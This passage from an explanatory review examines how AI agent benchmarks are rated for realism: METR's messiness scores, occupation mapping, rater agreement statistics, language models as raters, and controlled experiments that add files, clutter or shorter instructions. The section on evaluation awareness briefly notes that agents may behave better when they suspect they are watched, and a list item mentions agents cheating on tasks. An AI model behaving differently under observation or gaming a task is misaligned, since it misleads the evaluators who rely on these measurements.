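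A task that scored five points higher for messiness would thus have a predicted success rate about 40 percentage points lower. Kwa and colleagues call this relationship a linear approximation, and it can't extend much beyond their tasks. A research paper that scored 15 would have a predicted success rate about 96 points lower than an average METR task of the same length, which is impossible unless agents almost always succeeded at the average task.

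The units are also in some doubt. The caption to the graph of these results defines excess success as a difference, as above, but an appendix on another analysis divides that difference by the predicted rate. If the messiness result used the second definition, a task with a predicted success rate of 50% would lose about 4 percentage points for each point of messiness, not 8.

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group and tracked success rates on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had leveled off.

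All of these figures are out of date. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Less than a year later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and agents have improved since then. The messiness study is now useful only for the relationship it found, and only if that relationship still holds.

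### Agreement between the labelers

Kwa and colleagues report no agreement statistic for the messiness labels. They don't explain whether all three people labeled every task or divided the tasks, or how the labelers settled disagreements. If the labelers divided the tasks, differences in how strict they were would look like differences in messiness.

Agreement probably varied a lot between factors. Someone can check whether scoring is fully automatic by reading the scoring program, but deciding whether irreversible mistakes are likely takes three guesses. The paper does give consistency figures for a different judgment, grading solutions to problems in METR's own code. Contractors' grades correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, against about 0.9 for the people who maintained the code. METR's contractors therefore couldn't be assumed to agree, though this doesn't show that the messiness labels were poor.

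Random errors in the labels would make messiness look less important than it is. In a simple regression, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the score. If the reliability were 0.7, the observed 8.1 points would imply a true effect of about 11.6 points. Errors that weren't random could make messiness look more important than it is. For example, if the labelers knew which tasks agents had failed, they might have been more likely to rate those tasks as messy.

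### Adding up the factors

The score weights each factor equally, although several overlap. Suppose an agent has ten guesses at a hidden function. The guesses are a limited resource, the agent can't restore them once used, and wasting them early is an irreversible mistake. The agent also has to seek information. A single rule about guesses can therefore add three or four points, while complete confusion about what the customer wants might add one.

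Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, since about a hundred tasks are too few to estimate 16 weights with much confidence. But a total can't show which factors affect an agent's performance. The messy task gets four of its six certain points from unclear scoring. Another task could get three points for the consequences of error, two for a changing environment, and one for an opponent who exploits weaknesses. An agent that did well on one of these tasks might do badly on the other. Few ordinary jobs could score 16, however messy they were, because the two factors about changing the agent itself apply mostly to AI research.

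### Messiness and length

Messier tasks in METR's collection also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. Excess success is meant to remove the effect of length, but this works only if the recorded lengths are accurate. METR later estimated that 80% of single timed attempts by human experts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, a researcher estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

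Errors of this size can look like an effect of messiness. Suppose that a messy task truly takes two hours but METR recorded it as one. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope (β) of 1, the predicted success rate would be 50% and the true rate 33%. Kwa and colleagues would expect about the same difference of 17 percentage points from two extra points of messiness, but here it would come entirely from the error in the recorded time.

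It is hard to know whether such errors make tasks look longer or shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues count only successful human attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts on longer tasks succeeded, so they suspect that they underestimated how long those tasks take. METR suspects that most of the longest estimates are too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Underestimates would exaggerate the effect of messiness, and overestimates would hide part of it.

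The overlap also affects the time horizon. If long tasks are messier, some of the fall in success on them may come from their messiness rather than their length. METR accepts that its results depend heavily on which types of task are common at a given length, including how messy they are. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction.

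### Factors chosen with the agents of 2025 in mind

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the factors were "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". After seeing where agents struggled, they chose features they expected to make tasks harder and to matter for agents, so some relationship between the score and agents' failures was likely.

Testing the list on new tasks and new agents would be a better check. Kwa and colleagues expected adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after their study. Some of the weaknesses that prompted the list have since faded. METR reports that on one version of the symbolic regression task, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of attempts.

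People can also misjudge what makes a task hard for the agents available at the time. When METR scrambled the file names in one task, people took longer but an agent succeeded more often.

### Should the messier half have been the headline?

Witkin wanted METR to lead with the messier half of the tasks because no model in the original study succeeded on them more than 30% of the time, and because METR itself says these tasks are more like real work. Witkin adds that the study would have attracted far less attention if METR had done so.

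METR gave no comment before the article appeared. Its best answer is already in the paper, which found that agents improved at a similar rate on both halves. In the January 2026 note, one of the paper's main authors accepts that messiness is one of the ways METR's tests differ from real work, but argues that the most important number was the growth rate, not any model's exact horizon.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The level matters to someone who wants to know what an agent can do today, and here Witkin has a point. A reader who saw only the headline figure could easily have overestimated how useful early-2025 agents were for messy work.

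But a 30% ceiling on the messier half isn't a good measure of that usefulness either, because those tasks were also longer. Success on the messier tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points, so by May 2025 the most successful models must have completed at least 40% of them. The messier half also isn't especially realistic, since most of its tasks must have scored well below 8 and all of them scored lower than METR's estimate for a research paper.

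Forecasts depend more on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are now. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with the model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, agents would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years, but halving the speed of growth would delay it by another 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, even if horizons for messy work were 16 times shorter, agents would reach one working month only 2.4 years later, provided they kept improving at the same rate.

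The evidence for that condition is fairly thin. Equal rises in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal growth in time horizons. In METR's model, the odds of success are (h / t)^β, where h is the agent's horizon and t is the length of the task. A rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by 6, while a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies them by 9. If the first rise were on the less messy tasks and the second on the messier ones, and β were 1 for both groups, the horizon would have grown sixfold on the less messy tasks and ninefold on the messier ones. Separate time horizons for the two groups would be easier to compare, but they might be very imprecise. The METR note says there is too little data for some analyses of subsets.

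The similar trends also can't show how fast agents improve on tasks that score above 8. Neither Witkin's argument nor METR's establishes whether agents will improve just as fast on work that scores 12, or whether some combinations of factors will hold them back for much longer.

### A null result from newer agents

In 2026 a researcher looked again for features of METR's tasks that would explain why agents do better on some than on others, this time using OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to rate the tasks. The researcher placed the model in each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to judge about 25 yes-or-no factors.

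Some of these factors resemble METR's earlier ones, such as whether the agent can easily check its exact score and whether it can easily recover from mistakes. Others are new, such as whether the task is similar to tasks AI companies probably use in training, and whether known methods are enough to solve it. A few combine several other factors. For example, one is present when an agent can improve its solution in small steps using only known methods, or when the solution is obvious.

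The researcher compared the factors with how far agents' success differed from what task length predicted, averaged over Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The three factors that had seemed most promising beforehand had small effects with wide margins of error, and one was in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only whether known methods were sufficient had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

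The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task, and offers several reasons why the analysis might have missed it:

- METR's tasks are too alike. Nearly all are software tasks that a program can grade, and the differences may be clearer across a wider range of work.
- The ratings may be poor. Some definitions were vague, yes-or-no answers lose information, and the researcher checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings.
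- The success rates contain errors. An agent that cheats gets zero even if it could have done the task honestly, and some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people were timed on them.
- The predictions may be off, because human times are uncertain and the curve that METR fits to them may have the wrong shape.
- Several factors may matter at once and be correlated with one another in complicated ways.

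The researcher guesses that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training or allow steady improvement in small steps. The results made the researcher somewhat more inclined to think that simple, objective features of tasks can't easily capture the pattern.

This null result doesn't refute the 2025 finding, because the newer analysis used different factors, a different rater and stronger agents. The original factors may have mostly described the weaknesses of agents at the time, but GPT-5.4 rating the tasks badly could also explain the result. An easy way to test this would be to compare the original human labels with the newer agents' results on the same tasks. If messiness no longer predicted failure, the agents have probably changed, but if it still did, GPT-5.4's ratings or the new list of factors would be a more likely explanation for the null result.

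## How else have agent tasks been rated for realism, and do the raters agree?

METR counted features that might make its tasks harder for agents. Other researchers have matched test tasks to occupations, asked experts to score them, or tagged them by what makes them hard. Some have also studied whether the tested model treats the scenario as real. These methods measure different things, and published checks on raters rarely cover realism separately.

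### Matching tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, published by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues in March 2026, covers 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 read task instructions and pick all the categories that applied from two O*NET lists. One list runs from 23 job families down to single occupations, and the other contains 41 work activities, such as getting information. Because many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, the researchers drew tasks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks to sort.

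The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely neglect interacting with other people.

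These findings are about representativeness. They show that the benchmarks as a group contain too much programming to represent the economy, but not how closely any one task resembles the work it represents. The export repair would get the same labels whether the repository came from a real company or a researcher made it up.

Wang and colleagues recognize this gap and distinguish a task's relevance to an occupation from whether it captures the real scope, context and complexity of the work. They roughly estimate the second by counting the job families and activities each task involves. About 77% of tasks fall into more than one job family, but only 8.5% fall into more than three. A single activity is enough for 27% of tasks, while 33% need four or more.

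The count ranks the two running examples in the right order. The export repair would probably involve one job family and two or three activities, while the customer's complaint would add customer service and several kinds of communication. But an invented task to repair a function, draft a lease and plan a menu would score higher than either.

The same study also measures complexity. It uses Wood's component complexity, the number of distinct steps, and drops the coordinative and dynamic kinds because they are hard to estimate reliably from task descriptions. In practice, the researchers count steps from the record of an agent's attempt rather than from the task description. They use software to group the agent's clicks and commands into steps that each have a goal, then count the smallest of these steps.

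Based on the acts listed earlier, the tidy task would have a complexity of 5. The messy task would have a complexity of 3 if the customer misread the report and 6 if the report is wrong. However, an agent that wrongly assumed an error and rewrote a correct report might leave a record of six or more steps, and the task would then be counted as the more complex version. Wang and colleagues object, citing Hackman, that human completion times mix a task's demands with the ability of the people doing it. Their own count has a milder form of the same problem, because grouping repeated clicks removes some of an agent's habits but not its unnecessary steps.

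To check the measure, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighboring complexity levels. It picked the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent support for the ordering. But the researchers defined "more complex" as what a person planning the task would expect to take more steps, so the check can't show how much they lost by dropping the other two kinds.

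They use the measure to define an agent's autonomy:

Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is a success rate the user chooses, such as 80%. In most fields outside computing, business and office work, few benchmark tasks have more than six steps, so the formula can't be used to predict how an agent would handle, for example, a long legal case.

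### Asking experts

The most direct approach is to ask people. For GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts from each occupation rate how representative the tasks are. These raters know the work, but they can interpret "representative" in two ways. An accountant might give a task a high score because it closely resembles something they once did, or because it is a kind of task they do every week. In the mapping study, no benchmark covers more job families or activities than GDPval, which has only 220 tasks.

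Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked three psychologists to score a sample of 120 of the 4,335 tasks in *Agent-ValueBench* from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including "authenticity / task realism". The tasks put an agent in situations where two values conflict, such as caring for someone and being loyal to a group, without naming either value. Realism averaged 4.23, and 84% of the tasks scored at least 4. In a separate sample of 60 simulated environments, realism averaged 4.50.

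These scores are hard to interpret as measures of how closely the tasks resemble real work. Dong and colleagues define an authentic task as a plausible scenario for an agent to carry out, which is a weaker requirement than resembling real work. The psychologists were qualified to judge whether two values conflict, but the tasks come from 16 fields, and nothing suggests that the raters had worked in most of them. They also judged the tasks from descriptions and lists of functions, so they could easily have missed unrealistic details that appear only when someone does the task.

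Reviewers had also filtered the tasks during construction, removing 785 of 5,120 candidates and repairing or rewriting another 693, partly for lack of authenticity. High scores after such filtering mostly show that the later raters judged tasks by similar standards to the reviewers.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built its tasks from "skills", files of instructions that teach an agent a procedure. For each skill, the system found real documents online, and a language model wrote a request in the style of posts on public forums. Two experts rated 100 of the 842 tasks for realism, fit between task and environment, and whether an agent could solve them. One expert's ratings averaged 4.56 and the other's 4.71, with no separate figure for realism.

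One of these tasks has materials like those in the messy task but instructions closer to the tidy one, a difference that a single score can hide. It asks the agent to analyze how much of the world's nickel supply one country controls. The government statistics end in 2023, while an industry report covers 2024 and 2025. Nobody planted this mismatch, and a real analyst would have to deal with it. But the request lists all eight files the agent must produce and includes a warning not to invent a figure that is missing from the sources.

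### Judging a task by its materials

Some researchers judge realism by where a task's materials came from. For *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 7,882 tasks for training agents and copied 98.8% of the files directly from real sources. A language model chose some files as a starting point and others as an example of a finished product, then worked out what job would lead from one to the other. For instance, it paired a library that schedules reviews of study material with a flashcard app, and the task was to build the library into the app.

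The code in that example is real, but nobody had asked for the job. In a separate step, the same language model checked that the files supported each task, that the task needed more than copying files, and that it could run in a simulated environment. These checks don't show that anyone would pay for the work.

Zhou and colleagues also provide some evidence that real files alone are not enough. They compared three ways of building tasks, with 1,000 environments each. When a language model wrote the instructions first and then invented an environment, tasks averaged 11 files and an agent's successful attempts averaged 26 turns. Starting from real files raised the average to 283 files, but successful attempts still averaged only 28 turns. Pairing a starting point with a finished product raised that average to 45 turns.

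Across their tasks, the number of files had almost no association with the length of an attempt (0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the combination of starting material and finished product had a moderate one (0.314). The length of an attempt doesn't measure realism, and the counts again describe what an agent did. Still, a folder of authentic documents can come with a trivial job, such as summarizing one of them.

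### Tagging what makes tasks hard

Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, argue that test builders favor tasks that are easy to simulate and check, and so leave out much of what makes an assistant's work difficult. Their benchmark has 134 tasks in ten subject areas, set in simulated services such as email, calendars and shops. They tagged each task with any of six factors that applied:

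- Cross-service dependency: the agent has to reconcile information from several services.
- Contaminated initial state: some of the data is corrupt, inconsistent or incomplete at the start.
- Implicit goals: the agent has to infer what the user left out.
- Knowledge maintenance: the agent has to update lasting records and keep them consistent.
- Changing conditions: something in the environment changes during the task.
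- Checking after a change: the agent has to confirm that its action still had the intended effect.

The messy task would get the tag for implicit goals, probably the one for several services, and perhaps the one for a contaminated start because of the old documentation. The tidy task would get no tags, or one if a rater counts the broken function as contamination.

Long and colleagues ran 17 models on the benchmark and divided the variation in each model's scores between subject area and the complexity factors. They then averaged the results for stronger and weaker models.

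| Models, by overall score | Subject area | Complexity factors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

For the top eleven models, a task's factors therefore explain more of the variation than its subject area, such as email or shopping. If anything, the comparison slightly favors subject area, because with 134 tasks, ten random categories would explain about 7% of the variation by chance, while six random yes-or-no tags would explain about 4.5%. For the best models, subject area explains barely more than chance would. It matters more for the weakest models because they seem to lack basic competence in some areas.

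But like METR, Long and colleagues picked factors that they expected to cause trouble, so it isn't surprising that those factors did. They also didn't adjust for how long the tasks take people, and at least about two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained for every group.

Tasks with implicit goals scored 17.4 points lower, out of 100, than tasks with none of the factors. Tasks that depended on several services scored 11.6 points lower, and tasks that involved checking after a change scored 20.6 points lower, although there were few of these. The effects also add up, with the top models' average score falling from 0.83 on tasks with no factors to 0.62 on tasks with two.

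Tasks with implicit goals caused one of the largest drops in score but changed the agents' behavior relatively little. Long and colleagues suggest that agents carry out a sensible plan for the wrong goal. In the messy task, for example, an agent might efficiently "fix" a correct report. Measuring complexity by counting the steps in its transcript would miss most of what made the task hard.

These tags describe difficulty, and they measure realism only if real requests have the same features about as often. Long and colleagues took many of their ideas from records of how people use such assistants, which helps make the tasks realistic. They also extended tasks from existing benchmarks by adding complications, such as emails and a calendar that the agent must reconcile when booking a flight. Some travelers have that problem and others only need a flight, and the tags can't show whether the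 benchmark includes both kinds of request in realistic proportions.

### Does the agent think the task is real?

Separate research studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can ask the model how likely it is that the scenario is a test, or look for remarks about testing in its reasoning. This could provide a realism rating with little extra effort, since the model being tested does the rating.

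But it measures a different property. An agent might recognize an exact copy of a company's repository as a test because the customer's email address is an obvious placeholder, or because the bug is public and appeared in the agent's training data. It might also believe that an assignment is real work even if no employer would give it, as long as the files look ordinary. Real work can also look like a test, since some companies write bug reports as neat as the one in the tidy task. The answer depends on the model as well as the task, as difficulty does.

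The agent's belief that the scenario is real matters most in tests of how it behaves, because an agent may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. When a test measures whether the agent can do a job, it matters more that the task resembles the job.

### How much do the raters agree?

The published checks on these ratings cover quite different things.

| Source | Who judged | What the figure covers | Agreement reported |
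|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | People checking GPT-5's choices | Job families; work activities | 90.9%; 89.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Three psychologists | Average of six qualities | ICC of 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | Two experts | Tasks and grading criteria | 95.9% within one point |
| Long and colleagues | Not stated | Complexity factors | None |

The first row gives raw agreement, with no correction for chance. Since so many of the tasks involve programming, a rater who always answered "computing" would often be right. Also, instead of choosing categories themselves, the people graded the ones GPT-5 had chosen, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than arriving at it independently.

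The paper's main text describes this check as covering 90 tasks with two annotators, while an appendix describes 20 tasks from each benchmark, three graduate students, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The disagreements were mostly about vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or computing. These figures are good enough to support broad conclusions, such as the shortage of legal tasks, but they don't measure realism.

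The ICC of 0.78 is for the average of three psychologists. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of one:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R) = 0.78 / (3 − 2 × 0.78) = 0.54

Only about half of the variation in one psychologist's scores would come from differences between tasks. The panel's published margin of error, 0.70 to 0.84, corresponds to 0.44 to 0.64 for one rater. This is close to what individual O*NET analysts achieve for mental abilities such as deductive reasoning.

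Even the figure of 0.54 is for overall quality, which averages realism with five other items, such as whether the value conflict is substantial and whether the task can run. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.39. It would have been about 0.26 if the items were unrelated and about 0.64 if they were perfectly correlated, so the average correlation between items was only about 0.25. A task with a high overall score could therefore easily have a low score for realism. Single items also tend to be less reliable than averages, so one psychologist's rating of realism probably has a reliability below 0.54.

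The 95.9% in the third row is weak evidence that raters agree about realism, because only 100 of the 5,133 pairs of ratings it combines (2%) are about the realism of tasks. Another 4,833 pairs concern the criteria for grading agents' work, such as whether a criterion is relevant or whether a grader can observe it. For the three task qualities together, 98.0% of paired ratings fell within one point.

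Nearly all the scores are high, so the two experts had little room to differ by more than a point. Suppose the first gave 60% fives, 36% fours and 4% threes, and the second gave 73% fives, 25% fours and 2% threes. These proportions are invented, but they match the experts' averages of 4.56 and 4.71. Two people who drew scores at random in these proportions, without reading the tasks, would be within one point of each other about 96% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the 98% figure whether the experts agreed about which tasks were more realistic, though they may well have.

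Researchers also disagree when they rate one another's benchmarks. Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table comparing it with its rivals. Li and colleagues give their own benchmark full marks in every column, and give LiveClawBench partial marks for reflecting real demand and for having an authentic environment. Long and colleagues give LiveClawBench full marks in every column of their table. A third benchmark, ClawBench, gets full marks for its environment from Li and colleagues and a middle mark for a similar quality from Long and colleagues. The column definitions differ somewhat, which may explain part of the disagreement. But both teams have an interest in the result, and neither reports asking an outsider to fill in the table.

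Weak reporting is common. In an August 2026 survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. A larger review checked 1,304 benchmark papers against criteria that include realistic tasks. Treating realism as a checklist item lets a review cover that many papers, but both the export repair and the customer's complaint would pass, as they would with *Measuring what Matters*.

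### Language models as raters

Most of these projects used language models somewhere in the process, mainly because sorting tasks by hand takes so long. At five minutes per task, one person would need about 860 hours to sort the 10,288 tasks in the mapping study, and having a second person sort them too would double that. A model can also apply a new definition to every task overnight, whereas experts would have to start again.

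Models can also be consistent raters. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade one agent's attempts at 50 tasks twice, making 941 yes-or-no decisions each time. The two runs differed on 3.3% of the decisions, and each differed from human judgments on about 3.5%. Kappa against the human judgments was 0.90 for both runs, so the agreement is not an effect of one answer being much more common than the other. Dong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.91 between psychologists' scores and a model's scores for how far agents' behavior expressed each value.

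In both cases, though, the model applied detailed criteria to an agent's work. Good agreement on whether an agent produced every requested file doesn't establish good agreement on whether an assignment resembles an analyst's job, which is a much less specific question.

Models can also differ in how strictly they grade. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 graded the same 50 tasks, it ranked three agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 had on all six scores. But with access to the relevant skill, Claude Opus 4.8 met every completion criterion on 52% of tasks according to GPT-5.5 and 30% according to Sonnet 5.5. The human figure was 54%. If models differ this much over specific criteria, a rule that admits only tasks rated 4 or more for realism could produce very different benchmarks depending on which model rates the tasks.

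The closest thing to a test of a model as a realism rater is an audit in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same 100 tasks as the two experts. Its average score was 4.28, somewhat below both of theirs. Li and colleagues treat this as a consistent outside assessment, but similar averages are weak evidence of agreement, because the model and the experts could have rated entirely different tasks as the most realistic. The paper doesn't report a correlation across the 100 tasks, which would show whether they agreed on individual tasks.

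The audit also wasn't fully independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol is from the same model family as GPT-5.5, which wrote the tasks. Li and colleagues excluded GPT models from their comparison of agents because tasks written by GPT-5.5 might suit them. The lower scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't generally lenient in rating the tasks, but it could still have missed the same unrealistic details that GPT-5.5 did.

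Shared blind spots are a particular problem when the rater resembles the agents being tested. Suppose a model assumes that the customer is complaining about total sales, because that is the usual complaint in its training data. It would rate the goal as clear. An agent built on a similar model would make the same assumption, change total sales instead of the figure the customer meant, and fail. Because the task was rated clear, the researcher would conclude that ambiguity had little to do with the failure. This might have contributed to the null result from METR's tasks, where GPT-5.4 did the rating and two of the four agents were earlier GPT models.

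Human experts also have blind spots, but they are less likely to share the agent's. An experienced support worker would know that customers who complain about "the report" often mean a different report. Much of this knowledge is never written down, so a model may have no way to learn it. Using several models wouldn't help if they all lack it.

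## What happens to scores when the same task is made more realistic?

Studies that compare different tasks can't easily show how realism affects an agent's score. METR's messier tasks were also longer, for example, and tasks may differ in subject or difficulty in ways that nobody has measured. Changing only one feature of a task avoids this problem. The company could give an agent the export repair once with its tests and once without. The function and the fault would be the same both times, so they couldn't explain a difference in the scores.

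*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) keeps the instruction and the correct end state fixed and changes only the environment. It builds on simpler experiments with math problems, in which adding irrelevant information lowered models' accuracy even though the correct answer stayed the same.

Comparing the same tasks under two conditions still requires repeated attempts, because an agent's result can change by chance. An agent with an even chance of success would get different results in half of all pairs of attempts, a quarter in each direction, even if the two conditions were identical. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents attempted each task only once under each condition. Of 360 pairs of attempts, 52 went from success to failure and 20 went from failure to success. The average can also hide opposite effects. On the three software tasks, seven pairs improved and only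 one got worse.

### A whole company or nine files

In many benchmarks, someone who knows the task chooses the files that the agent will work with. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this helps the agent. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical firm from records donated by a real company, removing or rewriting anything that could identify the company. Two experts with over ten years in the industry then turned eight events from the company's history into tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier.

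Each task belongs to a particular employee on a particular date. In the more realistic version, the agent can open everything that employee could have opened, which is 775 files for some positions. In the other version, it gets only the files that one of the experts chose for the task, typically nine. The experts couldn't add, rename or summarize anything. The instructions, grading and computing budget were the same in both versions.

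Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did each task four times with the whole company's files and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 attempts. The eight tasks had 72 grading criteria in total. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the whole company's, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks.

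Hua and Lian also recorded whether the agent had read the documents it needed for each criterion. These are the raw figures, which differ slightly from the adjusted ones above:

| | Selected files | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the evidence | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| Met the criterion after finding it | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Met the criterion without finding it | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Met the criterion overall | 76.9% | 68.2% |

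Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both versions. If agents in the whole company had found it as often as agents with selected files, they would have met about 78% of the criteria (0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2%). Hua and Lian conclude that failing to find the evidence explains the whole difference in pass rates.

That may be slightly too strong, because the criteria whose evidence is hard to find may also be harder to meet even after an agent finds that evidence. If so, the 84.2% comes from an easier mix of criteria than the 82.7%, and the extra files may have hurt performance somewhat without the comparison showing it.

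Selecting files can also make a task harder. On one of the eight tasks, agents found the evidence equally often in both versions but scored 13.0 points lower with the selected files. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out records that help make sense of the evidence. On another task, one expert's first selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, and the expert added it only after a check.

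The choice of version also changed the gaps between the agents:

| Agent | Selected files | Whole company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% | 6.2 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% | 6.9 points |

The models ranked in the same order, but Opus's lead over Grok grew from 7.7 points with the selected files to 14.2 points with the whole company's files, so someone choosing between the two from the tidier test would have underestimated the difference. Hua and Lian attribute most of Opus's advantage to finding evidence, and Opus did lose the least access to evidence in the larger set of files. But finding evidence doesn't fully explain how the gaps changed, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most access, 22.3 points, and its pass rate fell only about as much as Opus's.

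Hua and Lian also found that scores on the same task differed by an average of 6.6 points depending on which expert had chosen the files. They treat this as evidence that competent experts build different tests. Much of the difference may be chance, however, because agents made only six attempts with each selection. The largest difference, 13.3 points, was on a shelf-life assessment, one of three tasks for which the experts had chosen exactly the same files.

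### Adding clutter

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added artificial clutter, whereas the extra files in the pharmaceutical company were ones an employee could really have seen. Its 200 tasks come from users' sessions on an agent platform called DuMate, and each starts with a reconstruction of the user's folder at the time of the request. A program then added old versions, backups, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content. At the lowest of three levels, it did this for about 35% of the files, up to three per task, and at the highest level for all of them, up to ten per task.

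Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, did the tasks. A checklist counts for 30% of each score, and another model's judgment of the quality of the work counts for the rest.

| Agent | Original folder | Most clutter | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.48 | 83.81 | 1.67 |
| Hermes | 81.81 | 61.73 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.39 | 62.86 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.82 | 69.37 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.21 | 48.72 | 9.49 |

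The agents used the same model, so the differences must come mostly from their harnesses. Clutter also changed the ranking. Hermes was 2 points ahead of OpenCode in the original folders but nearly 8 points behind it in the most cluttered ones. DuMate's score fell only slightly, but the tasks came from its own users, which may have given it an advantage.

This experiment shows how sensitive agents are to clutter, which isn't quite the same as how sensitive they are to realism. The original folders already contained the irrelevant files users had left there, so adding misleading versions of every file may make the folders less realistic. To find out, someone would have to count how many outdated or contradictory files people usually keep.

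### Shortening the instructions

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the instructions instead. They acknowledge that their original prompts contained the full context of each task, whereas people at work often have to figure out what to do. They therefore wrote shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work, and it did worse than with the full prompts, struggling in particular to work out the missing context.

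The drop is unsurprising, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects a weakness of GPT-5. The model could have recovered some of the missing details by reading the files carefully. Others, such as a manager's preferred format, may not be written down anywhere. An employee could ask about these but GPT-5 could not, so the shortened prompts are unrealistic in that respect.

It's also unclear that the shorter prompts were more realistic. Experts in each occupation had compared the clarity and detail of GDPval's instructions with what they would expect at work, and rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, about 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. If they were right, cutting more than half of the text made many prompts vaguer than real requests. But the experts may have missed some overspecified prompts, since people who already know the work can easily overlook how much a prompt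 explains. The experiment is good evidence that missing context hurts GPT-5's performance, but weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a typical request from a manager.

### When people slow down and the agent improves

A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of research papers, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". They replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names like "final". They also removed the report's name from the question and told the agent only that the answer was in one of the files.

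The success rate of an agent built on OpenAI's model o1 rose from 34% on the original version to 50% on the scrambled one, although people took longer on the scrambled version (53 minutes, compared with 24). On METR's time-horizon curve with a slope of 1, that increase in time would lower a 34% success rate to about 19%.

In the transcripts from the original version, the agent often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the new question gave it no name to search for, it looked more widely and found the right document more often. The improvement therefore probably came from the new wording of the question, not from the scrambled file names. Kwa and colleagues would have needed a third version, with the old question and the new file names, to separate the two effects.

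The result is also imprecise. The experiment included about a hundred attempts across the two versions. If these were split evenly, the margin of error on the 16-point rise would be about 19 points either way, so we can't be confident that the agent improved. But the experiment is still a reason not to assume that mess hurts people and agents alike. People rely on file names to decide what to open, while an agent can search the text of every file in seconds. The original version also had a kind of mess that a rater could easily miss but that is realistic, because people often get the name of a document slightly wrong.

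In any measure that uses human time to represent difficulty, a task with a scrambled folder would count as harder because people need longer, and an agent that could search the folder easily would appear to have a longer time horizon. To avoid this, researchers could time people and test agents on both the original task and the more realistic version. GDPval's experiment with short prompts would also have been more informative if human experts had worked from the same prompts, because their work might have suffered as much as GPT-5's.

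### What realism costs

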